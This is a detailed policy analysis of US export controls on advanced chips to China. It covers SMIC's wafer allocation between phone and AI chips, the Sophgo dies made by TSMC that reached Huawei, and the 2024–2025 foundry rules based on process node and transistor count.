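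Process improvements therefore help AI chips more than phone chips. If SMIC halved its defect density to 0.07, roughly TSMC's level in the 2023 comparison, each wafer would yield 553 good phone dies instead of 513, a gain of 8%. The number of good 910C dies would rise by more than half, from 32 to 50. A foundry can improve its process by making phone chips, which sell even while the process is immature, and get most of the benefit later when it makes AI chips.

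Designers can also shrink the die. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 worked for a phone chip but would give low yields on much larger AI chips. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered how smaller dies and advanced packaging might overcome this problem. Huawei had already taken this approach with the Ascend 950. In the example, its smaller dies raise the number of two-die processors per wafer from 16 to 41, although each processor contains less silicon.

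### How SMIC divides its capacity

SMIC doesn't publish the split between phone and AI chips, and outsiders disagree even about the total. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call this estimate conservative. In February 2026, ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* gave a figure of less than 20,000 for China's current output of relatively advanced chips, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. The difference between capacity and output hardly explains such a large gap. The Morgan Stanley estimate for 2025 was 7,000 wafers a month, mainly for Ascend.

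In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively low share of its capacity, because yields on large dies were poor and small phone processors made better business sense. They added that this could change quickly, and that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. They probably meant millions a year, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every one works.

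They expected Huawei to produce 805,000 Ascend processors in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Together, these processors would need about 1.46 million dies. At 32 good dies per wafer, SMIC could have made them all with about 3,800 wafers a month. That is 8% of the capacity they estimate, or 19% if total capacity is 20,000 wafers a month. The same wafers would have produced about 23 million Kirin 9000S chips over the year.

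The business case for making phone chips instead of AI processors is not obvious. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for an Ascend 950 with HBM. At 41 processors per wafer, that is $820,000 in revenue, and Huawei would have to earn about $1,600 on each of the 513 phone chips from a wafer to match it. The price of the AI processor also has to cover expensive memory and packaging, but these can hardly account for the whole difference. Phone chips probably looked better because they carried less risk, since a working AI die is worth little until someone obtains HBM to package with it.

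Potkin and Zhu reported in February 2024 that Huawei was prioritizing its Ascend AI chips and had slowed production of its Mate 60 phone. Buyers complained of waiting about a month for pre-orders. Low yields had limited the factory's output, and Huawei hoped the slowdown in phone production would be temporary. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Huawei declined to comment, but it is the most direct evidence that AI and phone chips compete for the same wafers.

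### Equipment controls without a phone carve-out

US controls on chipmaking equipment do not distinguish between phone chips and AI chips. They cover certain advanced tools and restrict supplies to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node integrated circuits". For processors, this means chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or any chip with non-planar transistors. A plant that makes only phone chips at 7 nm therefore falls under the same controls as an AI chip plant.

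The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restates a reason BIS first gave in 2022 for controlling chipmaking equipment, which is that China could also obtain advanced computing chips by producing them domestically. Exempting equipment used for phone chips would undermine those controls. A foundry can measure a chip before shipping it, but an etching machine can process whatever wafers its owner loads for many years. If BIS licensed the machine for phone chips, it would have to rely on the owner never to switch to masks for AI chips.

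The drawback of this design is that it also holds back phones. Despite its density, the Kirin 9030 performs like Android flagships from three years earlier. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. They attribute the gap to both the older process and Huawei's core designs. BIS says it has calibrated the controls to avoid significant effects on global commercial supply chains, which is a narrower aim than sparing Chinese phone makers.

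A rule based on process node is also hard to enforce, because most tools work on both sides of the line. In 2023 Patel and colleagues argued that most machines for depositing, etching and inspecting 7 nm chips could plausibly serve a 28 nm line too. They accused SMIC of buying tools for "28nm" and using them for 7 nm. Lithography machines can also serve both nodes. TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i, a deep-ultraviolet machine, to bring its 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month, and ASML could still sell this family of machines to China. In 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that even certain SMIC facilities could receive them.

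An equipment maker then knows exactly what it is selling but, much like a foundry with a doubtful datasheet, depends on the buyer to say what the machine will do. Companies had asked BIS to name the plants that make advanced-node chips. In December 2024 the agency added more companies to the Entity List, extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment for some of them, and published eight new red flags. Chinese buyers also had time to stockpile because, according to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often adopted matching controls six months later or not at all.

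The restriction on EUV machines is easier to enforce because a factory has little reason to buy an EUV machine for old nodes. The restriction has held, and it has made SMIC's advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. SMIC has still made 7 nm chips for both phones and AI.

### Do phone chips made abroad free capacity for AI?

Patel and colleagues argue that if phone and AI chips compete for SMIC's wafers, allowing Chinese companies to have phone chips made abroad could indirectly help China's AI industry. Xiaomi and Oppo, two of Huawei's rivals, have phone processors made at TSMC, so SMIC doesn't have to meet all of China's demand for phone chips and can give more capacity to AI. By the same reasoning, blocking those orders would send phone makers to SMIC and leave less capacity for Ascend AI chips.

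At the yields in the example, every 100 million phone chips a year would take up about 16,000 wafers a month, which is more than a third of the higher estimate of China's advanced capacity and most of the lower one. When TSMC stopped making AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024, demand for Kirin chips alone was already straining SMIC's 7 nm lines, leaving limited room for the displaced orders, according to Digitimes' *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* (2024). A year later, investingLive's *Huawei gains state backing as chip shortages worsen under U.S. curbs* reported that competition for domestic capacity was growing and AI start-ups were delaying projects.

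But a spare wafer adds an AI processor only if there is memory to go with it. Patel and colleagues calculated that China's advanced logic capacity could support more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, while the available HBM would suffice for about 300,000. Phone orders could therefore take many more wafers without reducing 910C production. One analyst told 经济观察报 in November 2026 that HBM was still a tighter bottleneck than advanced manufacturing. Wafers matter more for the Ascend 950 version that doesn't use HBM, and they will matter more generally as Chinese memory makers expand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM, counting only Chinese supply, to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028.

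The US rule of November 2026 halted many Chinese designers' phone chips at TSMC. Some of these designers have started to consider Chinese foundries as a backup, but those foundries have hardly any spare capacity. SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter. An analyst cited by 经济观察报 says Chinese foundries have already allocated nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity will arrive only in the second half. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage in 2027 that lasts until at least the middle of 2028.

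In the short run, then, displaced phone orders are more likely to wait than to push out AI chips, especially if Huawei and the Chinese government put AI first. Over a longer period, the phone orders could help SMIC's AI production by paying for new lines and giving engineers more wafers to learn from. None of these analysts has measured whether that benefit would outweigh the capacity that phone chips take up. Engineers also have less room to learn when a factory is full. Zhao said in November that SMIC had slowed its engineering and research wafers to get urgent customer orders out.

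## 2024: the Sophgo order and the halt to AI chips but not phone chips

Besides using SMIC, Huawei obtained millions of dies for its AI chips from TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since September 2020. TSMC had made the dies for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denies any dealings with Huawei. Only a month after the discovery in October 2024, the US government stopped TSMC from shipping AI chips to Chinese customers, but phone chips continued to ship.

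### A TSMC die on a Huawei card

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for training AI models, and ground down its processor to examine it, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Asia Times recounts that TechInsights identified the processor as an Ascend 910B in a report of October 9, 2024. The teardown showed that TSMC had made the main die on a 7 nm process. Earlier that year, Tom's Hardware had attributed the 910B die to SMIC from photographs of the silicon. Both attributions may be right, since Huawei could sell processors with dies from two foundries under one name.

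BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public on October 22. A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC had learned on October 11 that chips made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei. By the time the news broke, TSMC had stopped shipping to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities, according to the official (Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the US changed its rules in 2020, which could be literally true if another company placed the orders.

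A few days later, Reuters named the customer as Sophgo, which had ordered a chip that matched the die in the 910B, as Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Sophgo replied that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It also gave TSMC a report on its internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. The comparison of the two dies is not public, so outsiders know of the match only through Reuters' unnamed sources. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in a group of 16 Chinese companies. It also listed PowerAir, a Singapore company that the South China Morning Post had linked to the possible diversion of TSMC chips (Taipei Times (2025)).

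### Two to three million dies

Estimates of the number of dies differ by almost half. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. The two higher figures are so close that they may share a source.

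Huawei can use one of these dies in a 910B or two in a 910C. If it lost none in packaging, 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. That is close to the 1.6 million 910Cs for which Patel and colleagues think China had obtained memory. The dies would cover about two years of Ascend production at the rate they expected for 2025.

At the yields in the earlier example, SMIC would have needed about 90,000 wafers to produce 2.9 million good dies of this size. The same wafers could yield about 46 million Kirin 9000S phone processors. A leak of AI dies from Taiwan could therefore also help Huawei make phones in China, by freeing SMIC's wafers for phone processors.

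A year after the halt, Huawei was still using the dies. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found them in several samples of the 910C, together with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that the die was the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a more recent or more advanced one. If so, the teardown revealed no new leak. It showed how long the effects of a single false order can last, because dies keep well in storage and a foundry can't recall them.

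### How Sophgo described the order

No purchase order, datasheet or declaration from Sophgo has become public. The closest account is in a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on China, which says that Sophgo ordered the dies "as if they were their own products" before diverting them to Huawei. But the footnote to that sentence cites only a Reuters story of October 22, 2024, several days before Reuters reported on Sophgo's suspension.

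In a letter to BIS in August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that Chinese companies or their fronts could previously "simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user. The letter describes a weakness in the old rules but does not establish what Sophgo told TSMC. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip* reports, citing Reuters, that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC, but the Reuters story in Claims Journal contains no such statement. Reuters had written in November 2024 that it could not determine how the die ended up in Huawei's processor.

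Early coverage mentioned phone chips only as a product Huawei might have received. In October 2024 the news site The Information reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made smartphone or AI chips for Huawei, according to Taipei Times (2024). That question did not concern how a customer had labeled an order.

There is also reason to doubt that Sophgo labeled the die as a phone chip. Heim judged that it was designed for AI applications, and Sophgo already sold AI chips, so presenting it as an AI product would not have seemed unusual. Sophgo had to hide the buyer and perhaps the chip's performance. The public evidence on this case, the best-documented leak from a foundry, therefore shows a false declaration, but not that anyone passed off an AI chip as a phone or communications chip.

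### What TSMC could have noticed

A foundry checking whether Sophgo was a shell company would have found an established chip designer with real products. Micree Zhan founded it in 2019 to sell AI chips developed at Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining chips, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Bitmain's AI chips are real and radioactive*. The journalist Tim Culpan writes in Culpium's *TSMC Planned to Make Bitmain Chips in the US* that Bitmain had been one of TSMC's most important customers. Taiwan's economics ministry described the unnamed customer in the case as an "old client" from before the 2020 deadline for cutting off Huawei. It was not on the Entity List.

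The order itself looked less ordinary. Sophgo's BM1688, the class of chip used in small computers for tasks such as analyzing video, performs 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 128, well under half that of the typical phone chip in the earlier comparison. The die that reached Huawei measures about 665 square millimeters, based on Epoch AI's figure for the 910C. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, it could hold about 66 billion, too many for TSMC to clear it by the simple area test in Red Flag 19.

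Sophgo's order was also remarkably large for a company with a modest business in small AI computers. It was for nearly 3 million data-center dies, if the higher estimates are right, and TSMC could have asked where the finished accelerators were on sale.

Another clue was the new chip's reported close resemblance to the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the 2020 cutoff. The older chip's compute die measured 456 square millimeters, according to TechInsights. An engineer who compared the two layouts might have noticed the similarity. A search for an exact copy would probably have failed, since die photographs published in 2024 also show significant differences between the two generations, including fewer cores in the 910B. TSMC would also have needed a reason to compare two customers' confidential files, which its business model gives it a strong incentive to avoid.

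Taiwanese prosecutors had investigated Bitmain over two alleged front companies, WiseCore and IC-Link, set up in Taiwan to design AI chips. The case was about poaching engineers, not export controls, and the prosecutors deferred prosecution. It might still have made TSMC more cautious about a Bitmain affiliate.

None of these signs proved that the chip was illegal. Nvidia's H20 has an even larger die and stayed below the 2023 thresholds. Under the same formulas, a data-center die of 665 square millimeters needed no license for an unlisted Chinese customer if its TPP was below about 2,130. TSMC therefore needed to know the chip's TPP, and it would normally ask Sophgo for that figure.

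TSMC has made this point in its own defense. In its 2024 annual report, it mentioned only its limited view of who uses its chips. In its 2025 report, it added that controls often depend on features or performance that foundries "may not be able to verify independently." Heim, however, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to a company like Huawei.

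The disagreement matters legally because two rules applied. Under the Huawei rule, TSMC needed a license if it knew that the dies would go to Huawei, so a convincing lie by the customer is at least a partial defense. The performance rule covered every buyer in China, so if the die exceeded the threshold, TSMC needed a license to ship it to Sophgo even if Sophgo meant to keep every one. The House committee dates the deliveries to 2023 and 2024, and the thresholds changed in October 2023, so whether the die exceeded them may depend on when it was shipped.

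TSMC couldn't observe a transfer to Huawei, and a design file does not prove who drew it. The information TSMC did have may also have been scattered across the company. Culpan reports that its most senior managers were at first unaware of a plan to make Bitmain chips at its new factory in Arizona, which he considers normal for a company with hundreds of clients and thousands of products. Similarly, one department may have known the size of Sophgo's die and another the size of its order, without anyone connecting the two.

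TSMC had enough information to ask Sophgo who was buying so many large AI dies. Whether it asked, and what Sophgo answered, is not public.

### A penalty of $1 billion that nobody has announced

In April 2025, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. The House committee chairman's letter, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the value of Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million, which would make the maximum fine about $1 billion. The $500 million works out to about $170 per die, a small part of the price of an AI accelerator.

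The formula sets only a ceiling, and past settlements vary widely in how close they come to it:

| Company | Value of the shipments | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023), hard disk drives to Huawei | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Applied Materials (2026), chipmaking equipment to SMIC | About $126 million | $252 million | 200%, the maximum |
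| TSMC, if the maximum applied | About $500 million | $1 billion | 200% |

At Seagate's rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million.

Notebookcheck's statement that TSMC "got fined $1 billion" appears to be wrong, since the public record shows no penalty so far. BIS usually begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. In April 2025, Reuters knew of no public action against TSMC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes the February 2026 settlement as the second-highest in BIS history, which rules out a $1 billion fine before then. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC wrote that it was still cooperating with the authorities and listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. The House committee's letter still called the penalty "potential" in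 August 2026.

Even the full fine would be only about 2% of TSMC's net income for 2025. Losing access to American equipment would be far more serious, so a foundry may worry less about the fine than about the US government treating it as an unreliable partner.

### The instruction of November 2024

Before the investigation finished, BIS sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. Such letters let BIS impose a requirement without the long process of writing a rule. The Korea Times' *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (2024), which carries a Reuters report, reports, based on one person familiar with the letter, that it covered China-bound chips of 7 nm or more advanced designs that power AI accelerators and graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centers use for AI. TSMC told the affected customers that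 it would suspend shipments from November 11.

The letter also stopped orders from Chinese companies other than Sophgo before anyone had accused them of passing chips to Huawei. This gave the US government time to find out whether they were also doing so.

Early reports differed on the scope of the halt. The Chinese semiconductor news site Ijiwei wrote that TSMC would suspend chips at 7 nm or below for "AI and GPU customers," according to the Reuters report. Caixin Global's *TSMC Suspends Shipments of More Advanced Chips to Mainland Clients, Sources Say* (2024) referred more cautiously to "some" AI chips. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* reports that TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would stop producing their most advanced chips, and that the restriction affected designs at 7 nm and below. A reader could take that restriction to include phone and car chips, since many of them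 use the same processes.

The narrower reading has better support. Reuters, Ijiwei and Caixin all limit the halt to AI chips or to AI chips and GPUs, and the executives who spoke to Caixin came from AI chip companies. TSMC also made phone processors for Xiaomi in 2025. But neither the US government nor TSMC confirmed an exemption; the Commerce Department declined to comment, and TSMC said only that it was committed to complying with the law. The text of the letter is not public, and Reuters did not mention phone or car chips. People who spoke of a phone exemption inferred it from what the letter reportedly covered. The inference is weaker for car chips, because some of them are built largely to run AI models.

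### Sorting chips by what the customer calls them

To apply the letter, TSMC had to consider what kind of product a chip was as well as which circuits it contained. A modern phone processor contains a graphics unit and an AI unit, so an order to stop every chip with such circuits would have stopped phone chips too.

Under the letter, if the Shanghai company ordered a 7 nm processor, TSMC would ask what kind of chip it was before making the existing checks on the customer's name and the chip's performance. TSMC would suspend the order if the company called the chip an AI accelerator or a GPU, whether or not it exceeded a performance threshold, but the order could continue under the existing rules if the company called it a phone processor.

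TSMC already knew which Chinese clients designed AI chips, so it probably did not need to interview every customer. It notified several of these clients directly. Executives at a handful of them told Caixin that TSMC had given no further details, so they may not have known which features of their chips had caused the suspension.

TSMC needed explicit US permission to restart production for an affected customer. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* predicted that the government would probably have to assess each chip individually. A company with several designs would then need a separate review of each project's technical details, rather than one decision covering the whole company. The number and outcomes of these reviews are not public.

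Sorting by product has practical advantages. TSMC makes thousands of different chips, and a customer's description lets it rule out most of them without analyzing their layouts. The instruction took effect a month after TSMC discovered the diversion, whereas BIS often takes many months to write a rule. The instruction also protected most of the trade that the US government did not want to stop. A phone company with a known model, a launch date and a long history of orders could keep ordering much as before.

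Screening orders by the chip's label would have stopped the Sophgo order if Sophgo presented the die as an AI chip, but only because Sophgo had no reason at the time to hide the chip's purpose. After the halt was in the news, buyers knew not to describe their chips as AI chips.

A buyer could easily give a chip a false label, but some labels would be hard to defend. Nobody could credibly call a 665-square-millimeter die a phone processor, because it would be about six times as large as a typical one. But the buyer could split the design into smaller dies, like the 81-square-millimeter example in the discussion of the 2023 formulas, and have a packaging company join them later. TSMC would then see a die with a plausible size and name. If its engineers examined the design, they might notice that most of the area was arithmetic hardware and that the parts for cameras and calls were missing.

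TSMC can also check the finished product. If a customer orders 10 million phone processors, roughly that many phones should eventually appear in shops, and TSMC can buy one and open it. This works best for large brands and is much less useful for a designer that sells to many small device makers. In either case, the first chips will have shipped long before the phones go on sale.

Accurate labels can also lead to bad decisions. Sophgo's BM1688 is an AI chip in both name and purpose, yet its AI performance is less than half that of the typical phone chip. If a designer ordered such a chip at 7 nm, the letter would block it but allow the more powerful phone chip. The reported wording would not cover Bitcoin-mining chips, which are neither AI accelerators nor GPUs. Culpan calls them "remarkably similar" to AI chips because both do huge amounts of arithmetic, and Bitmain had access to TSMC's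 5, 4 and 3 nm processes. A real mining chip may be useless for AI, but a foundry that relies on the product name cannot tell it from an AI chip sold as a mining chip.

The phone label creates a further problem when Huawei is the hidden buyer, because the 2020 rule bars TSMC from making phone processors for Huawei as well as AI chips. A front company could accurately describe a Huawei phone chip as a phone chip and pass the product test, but the order would still violate the rule. No public evidence shows that this has happened at TSMC, but Huawei has an obvious motive, since SMIC has struggled to meet demand for Huawei's Kirin processors. To catch such an order, TSMC has to investigate the buyer, because the chip would be correctly labeled.

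The letter also bound only TSMC, because an "is informed" letter applies only to the company that receives it. A Chinese designer whose order TSMC had suspended could therefore try another foundry that had not received one. BIS had faced the same problem in 2022, when it first restricted Nvidia, AMD and several equipment makers by letter and later extended the restrictions to other companies through general rules. In January 2025 it extended the foundry restrictions in the same way.

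## January 2025: a presumption based on process node and transistor count

On January 15, 2025, BIS announced a rule for all foundries and packaging companies whose chips fall under US jurisdiction, not just TSMC. Until then, a foundry could ship a 7 nm chip to an unlisted Chinese customer unless something suggested that the chip was controlled. Under the rule, BIS presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip, and the foundry needs a specified kind of evidence to ship it without a license. Companies had to comply from January 31.

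The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List the same day. In its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS head Alan Estevez said the agency was "holding foundries accountable" for checking that their chips do not reach restricted companies.

### Why BIS stopped relying on the customer's figures

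The 2023 rule measured a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), and the foundry usually had to take that figure from the customer. Red Flag 19 was meant to help a foundry notice a false figure, but it applied only to chips with more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds, and for those chips the red flag gave a foundry nothing to check the customer's figure against.

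A buyer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging company build them into a more powerful product. The foundry might not be allowed to study the design file.

BIS therefore based the new rule on two facts that companies in the supply chain can check, the process node and the transistor count. Neither measures how well a chip runs AI models, so together they are a rough substitute for the earlier, accurate measure, which foundries could not verify.

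### Controlled until the evidence shows otherwise

The presumption covers every "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", which BIS defines as a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. This includes phone processors, modems and car chips as well as AI accelerators, because the definition doesn't depend on whether a chip is meant for AI.

When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. The data-center presumption matters most for phone chips, because the 2023 rule did not control chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they were not meant for data centers. A foundry must now overcome the presumption before it can rely on that exclusion, so it needs evidence even for a modem with hardly any AI capability.

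CSIS noted that the presumption reached further than the industry had expected. The US government could refuse the export of a 16 nm chip far below the performance thresholds simply because the foundry could not obtain a reliable statement about the chip.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a distributor that sells finished Qualcomm processors to a phone maker in Shenzhen can classify them as it did before. The presumption also does not change the performance thresholds. A data-center chip with a TPP of 5,000 falls under 3A090.a regardless of how many transistors it has.

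BIS wrote the foundry rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, which would have required licenses for 3A090.a chips worldwide. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The foundry rule's presumption remained, and exporting a 3A090.a chip to a Chinese company still required a license that BIS was likely to refuse.

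### When the designer's word is enough

If BIS trusts a chip's designer, a foundry can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other attestation that gives the chip's TPP and performance density and shows that it falls outside 3A090.a. This applies however many transistors the chip has.

BIS accepts such statements from approved designers and initially listed 33 of them. They include Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, three of the largest designers of phone chips, along with Nvidia, Nokia, Boeing and Tesla. A committee of US government agencies chose them after considering factors such as their export record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips. Companies that apply to join the list must accept on-site reviews by US officials.

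BIS also accepts statements from authorized designers, which need no individual vetting at first. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and members of international export control arrangements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel is outside the eligible groups.

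The designer must also agree to give the foundry information about itself and its chips. Every quarter, the foundry reports to BIS which presumed or actual 3A090.a chips it sold to each authorized designer, and how many. It attaches a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer. Some cover basic details, such as whether the company lacks a website or its phone number has the wrong country code. Others concern the order, such as whether it is too large for the company or the price is suspiciously high. A "yes" is a red flag unless the foundry can resolve it.

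The form's question about order size would have been relevant to Sophgo's purchase of millions of data-center dies, but BIS requires the form only for authorized designers. Chinese companies such as Sophgo cannot become authorized designers or join the approved list. BIS excludes them because they could face "significant pressure" to give foundries false information to get restricted chips made.

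Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approved status, and would have remained authorized for only 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the change to December 31, 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says that companies needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. BIS estimated that the extension would add 20 approved designers.

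### Counting the transistors in a package

If BIS does not accept the designer's word, the foundry can still overcome the presumption with a transistor count from the company that packages the chip. Such a count was the only way for a Chinese designer to get an advanced chip from TSMC without a license.

The count begins with each die:

**Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area**

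As with Red Flag 19, this can greatly overstate the real number, so a foundry can turn to the design file in borderline cases.

The legal limit applies to the whole package:

**Aggregated approximated transistor count = the sum for all advanced logic dies in the finished package**

The sum includes dies from other foundries, which Red Flag 19 did not require a foundry to count. It leaves out memory dies and any logic dies made on older processes with planar transistors.

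BIS accepts the transistor count from the foundry, if it does the packaging outside China, Macau and the other D:5 countries, or from an approved packaging company. BIS initially listed 24 approved companies, including the packaging specialists ASE and Amkor as well as TSMC and Samsung. According to CSIS, none is Chinese.

A foundry that packages chips in China cannot use its own transistor count, but the rule sets no such location condition for approved packaging companies. TSMC apparently chose to be stricter than the rule. CSIS cites reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders to China for packaging, even to the plants of approved companies.

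The limit depends on the year and on whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM):

| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rule sets a higher transistor limit for exports "completed in 2027" and another for "2029 or thereafter", but leaves out 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake. Under a literal reading, a foundry could ship a chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM without a license in 2027, would need a license in 2028, and could ship it without one again in 2029. BIS presumably meant the 2027 limit of 35 billion to apply in 2028 as well.

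A second, more serious error is in the closing paragraph of the legal text, under which foundries must presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* 30 billion. The explanation that BIS published with the rule uses "exceeding" instead, which is the only version that makes sense.

HBM matters less here than it did in Red Flag 19, which applied only to packages that contained it. Nvidia's L40S has no HBM, so it did not meet the red flag's criteria, but it is far above the new limit. A chip with 29 billion transistors, however, can have HBM and still pass.

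That could matter to a Chinese company short of HBM. BIS requires a license to send HBM to China, but its HBM entry excludes packages that combine HBM with a logic chip and are mainly for processing. The company could therefore import HBM inside a small accelerator packaged in Taiwan, even if it could not import the HBM separately.

In November 2026, BIS reduced these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

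### Four orders from Shanghai

Suppose the Shanghai company from the earlier example places four different orders with TSMC in 2025. It is not on the Entity List, and BIS doesn't accept its datasheets, so whether each chip overcomes the presumption depends on its transistor count.

| Order | Advanced logic area | Transistors | Result of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 140 mm² | 15.8 billion | Overcomes the presumption |
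| Separate modem | 70 mm² | 7 billion | Overcomes the presumption |
| Large AI die | 665 mm² | About 66 billion | License needed |
| Three small AI dies in one package | 244 mm² | 24 billion | Overcomes the presumption |

The phone processor has the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured on Huawei's Kirin 9030, with 113 million transistors per square millimeter. It has about half the permitted number of transistors, so TSMC can use the die area to confirm that it is under the limit, without opening the design file. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can make the attestation itself. If the Shanghai company wants a Chinese company to package it, nobody can give an attestation that BIS accepts, so the same harmless chip needs a license.

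The modem's size is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, the die would have to be 300 square millimeters to reach the limit, more than twice the area of the phone processor.

The large AI die is the same size as those Sophgo ordered. Under the 2023 rule, TSMC needed to know whether the die's TPP was above or below about 2,130. Under the foundry rule, the die is too large to clear by its area, and to clear by transistor count, its design file would have to show less than half the transistors the process allows. A datasheet showing a low TPP would not help, even if it were truthful, because it would come from a Chinese designer. This is a big improvement for an order like Sophgo's, because the buyer would have to deceive TSMC about the size of a die that TSMC itself makes.

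The three small dies are of the kind described in the discussion of the 2023 formulas, each with a tenth of the H100's area, transistors and arithmetic performance. Together they have a TPP of about 4,750 and a performance density of 19.4. If they are for data centers, they belong in 3A090.a, yet an approved packaging company could truthfully attest that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. (If the process can fit more than about 123 million transistors into a square millimeter, the estimate from the area would be too high, and the company would have to use the design file.)

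A fourth die would bring the total to 32 billion, which is over the limit. The rule therefore does restrict combining small dies, the method that worried BIS. Before the rule, a foundry that knew nothing about the packaging had no figure for the finished product. Now someone BIS has vetted must count every advanced logic die in it, but the limit is high enough to let a fairly powerful chip pass.

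### No single limit separates phones from accelerators

Transistor count would be a good substitute for performance if all chips got about the same performance from each transistor. They don't:

| Chip | TPP | Transistors | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 80 billion | 198 |
| Nvidia L40S | More than 5,800 | About 76 billion | About 76 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 80 billion | 30 |
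| Typical phone processor | 320 | Up to 11 billion | At least 29 |

The H100 and H20 use the same die and therefore have the same transistor count, although the H100 has nearly seven times the performance of the H20.

An accelerator with just under 30 billion transistors could reach a TPP of about 5,900 if it used them as effectively as the H100 does. That is two and a half times the TPP of the H20 and well above the 4,800 at which even a chip for other purposes falls under 3A090.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. This was reasonable for the leading accelerators of the time, which were much larger, but it is less convincing for chips designed specifically to stay below the limit.

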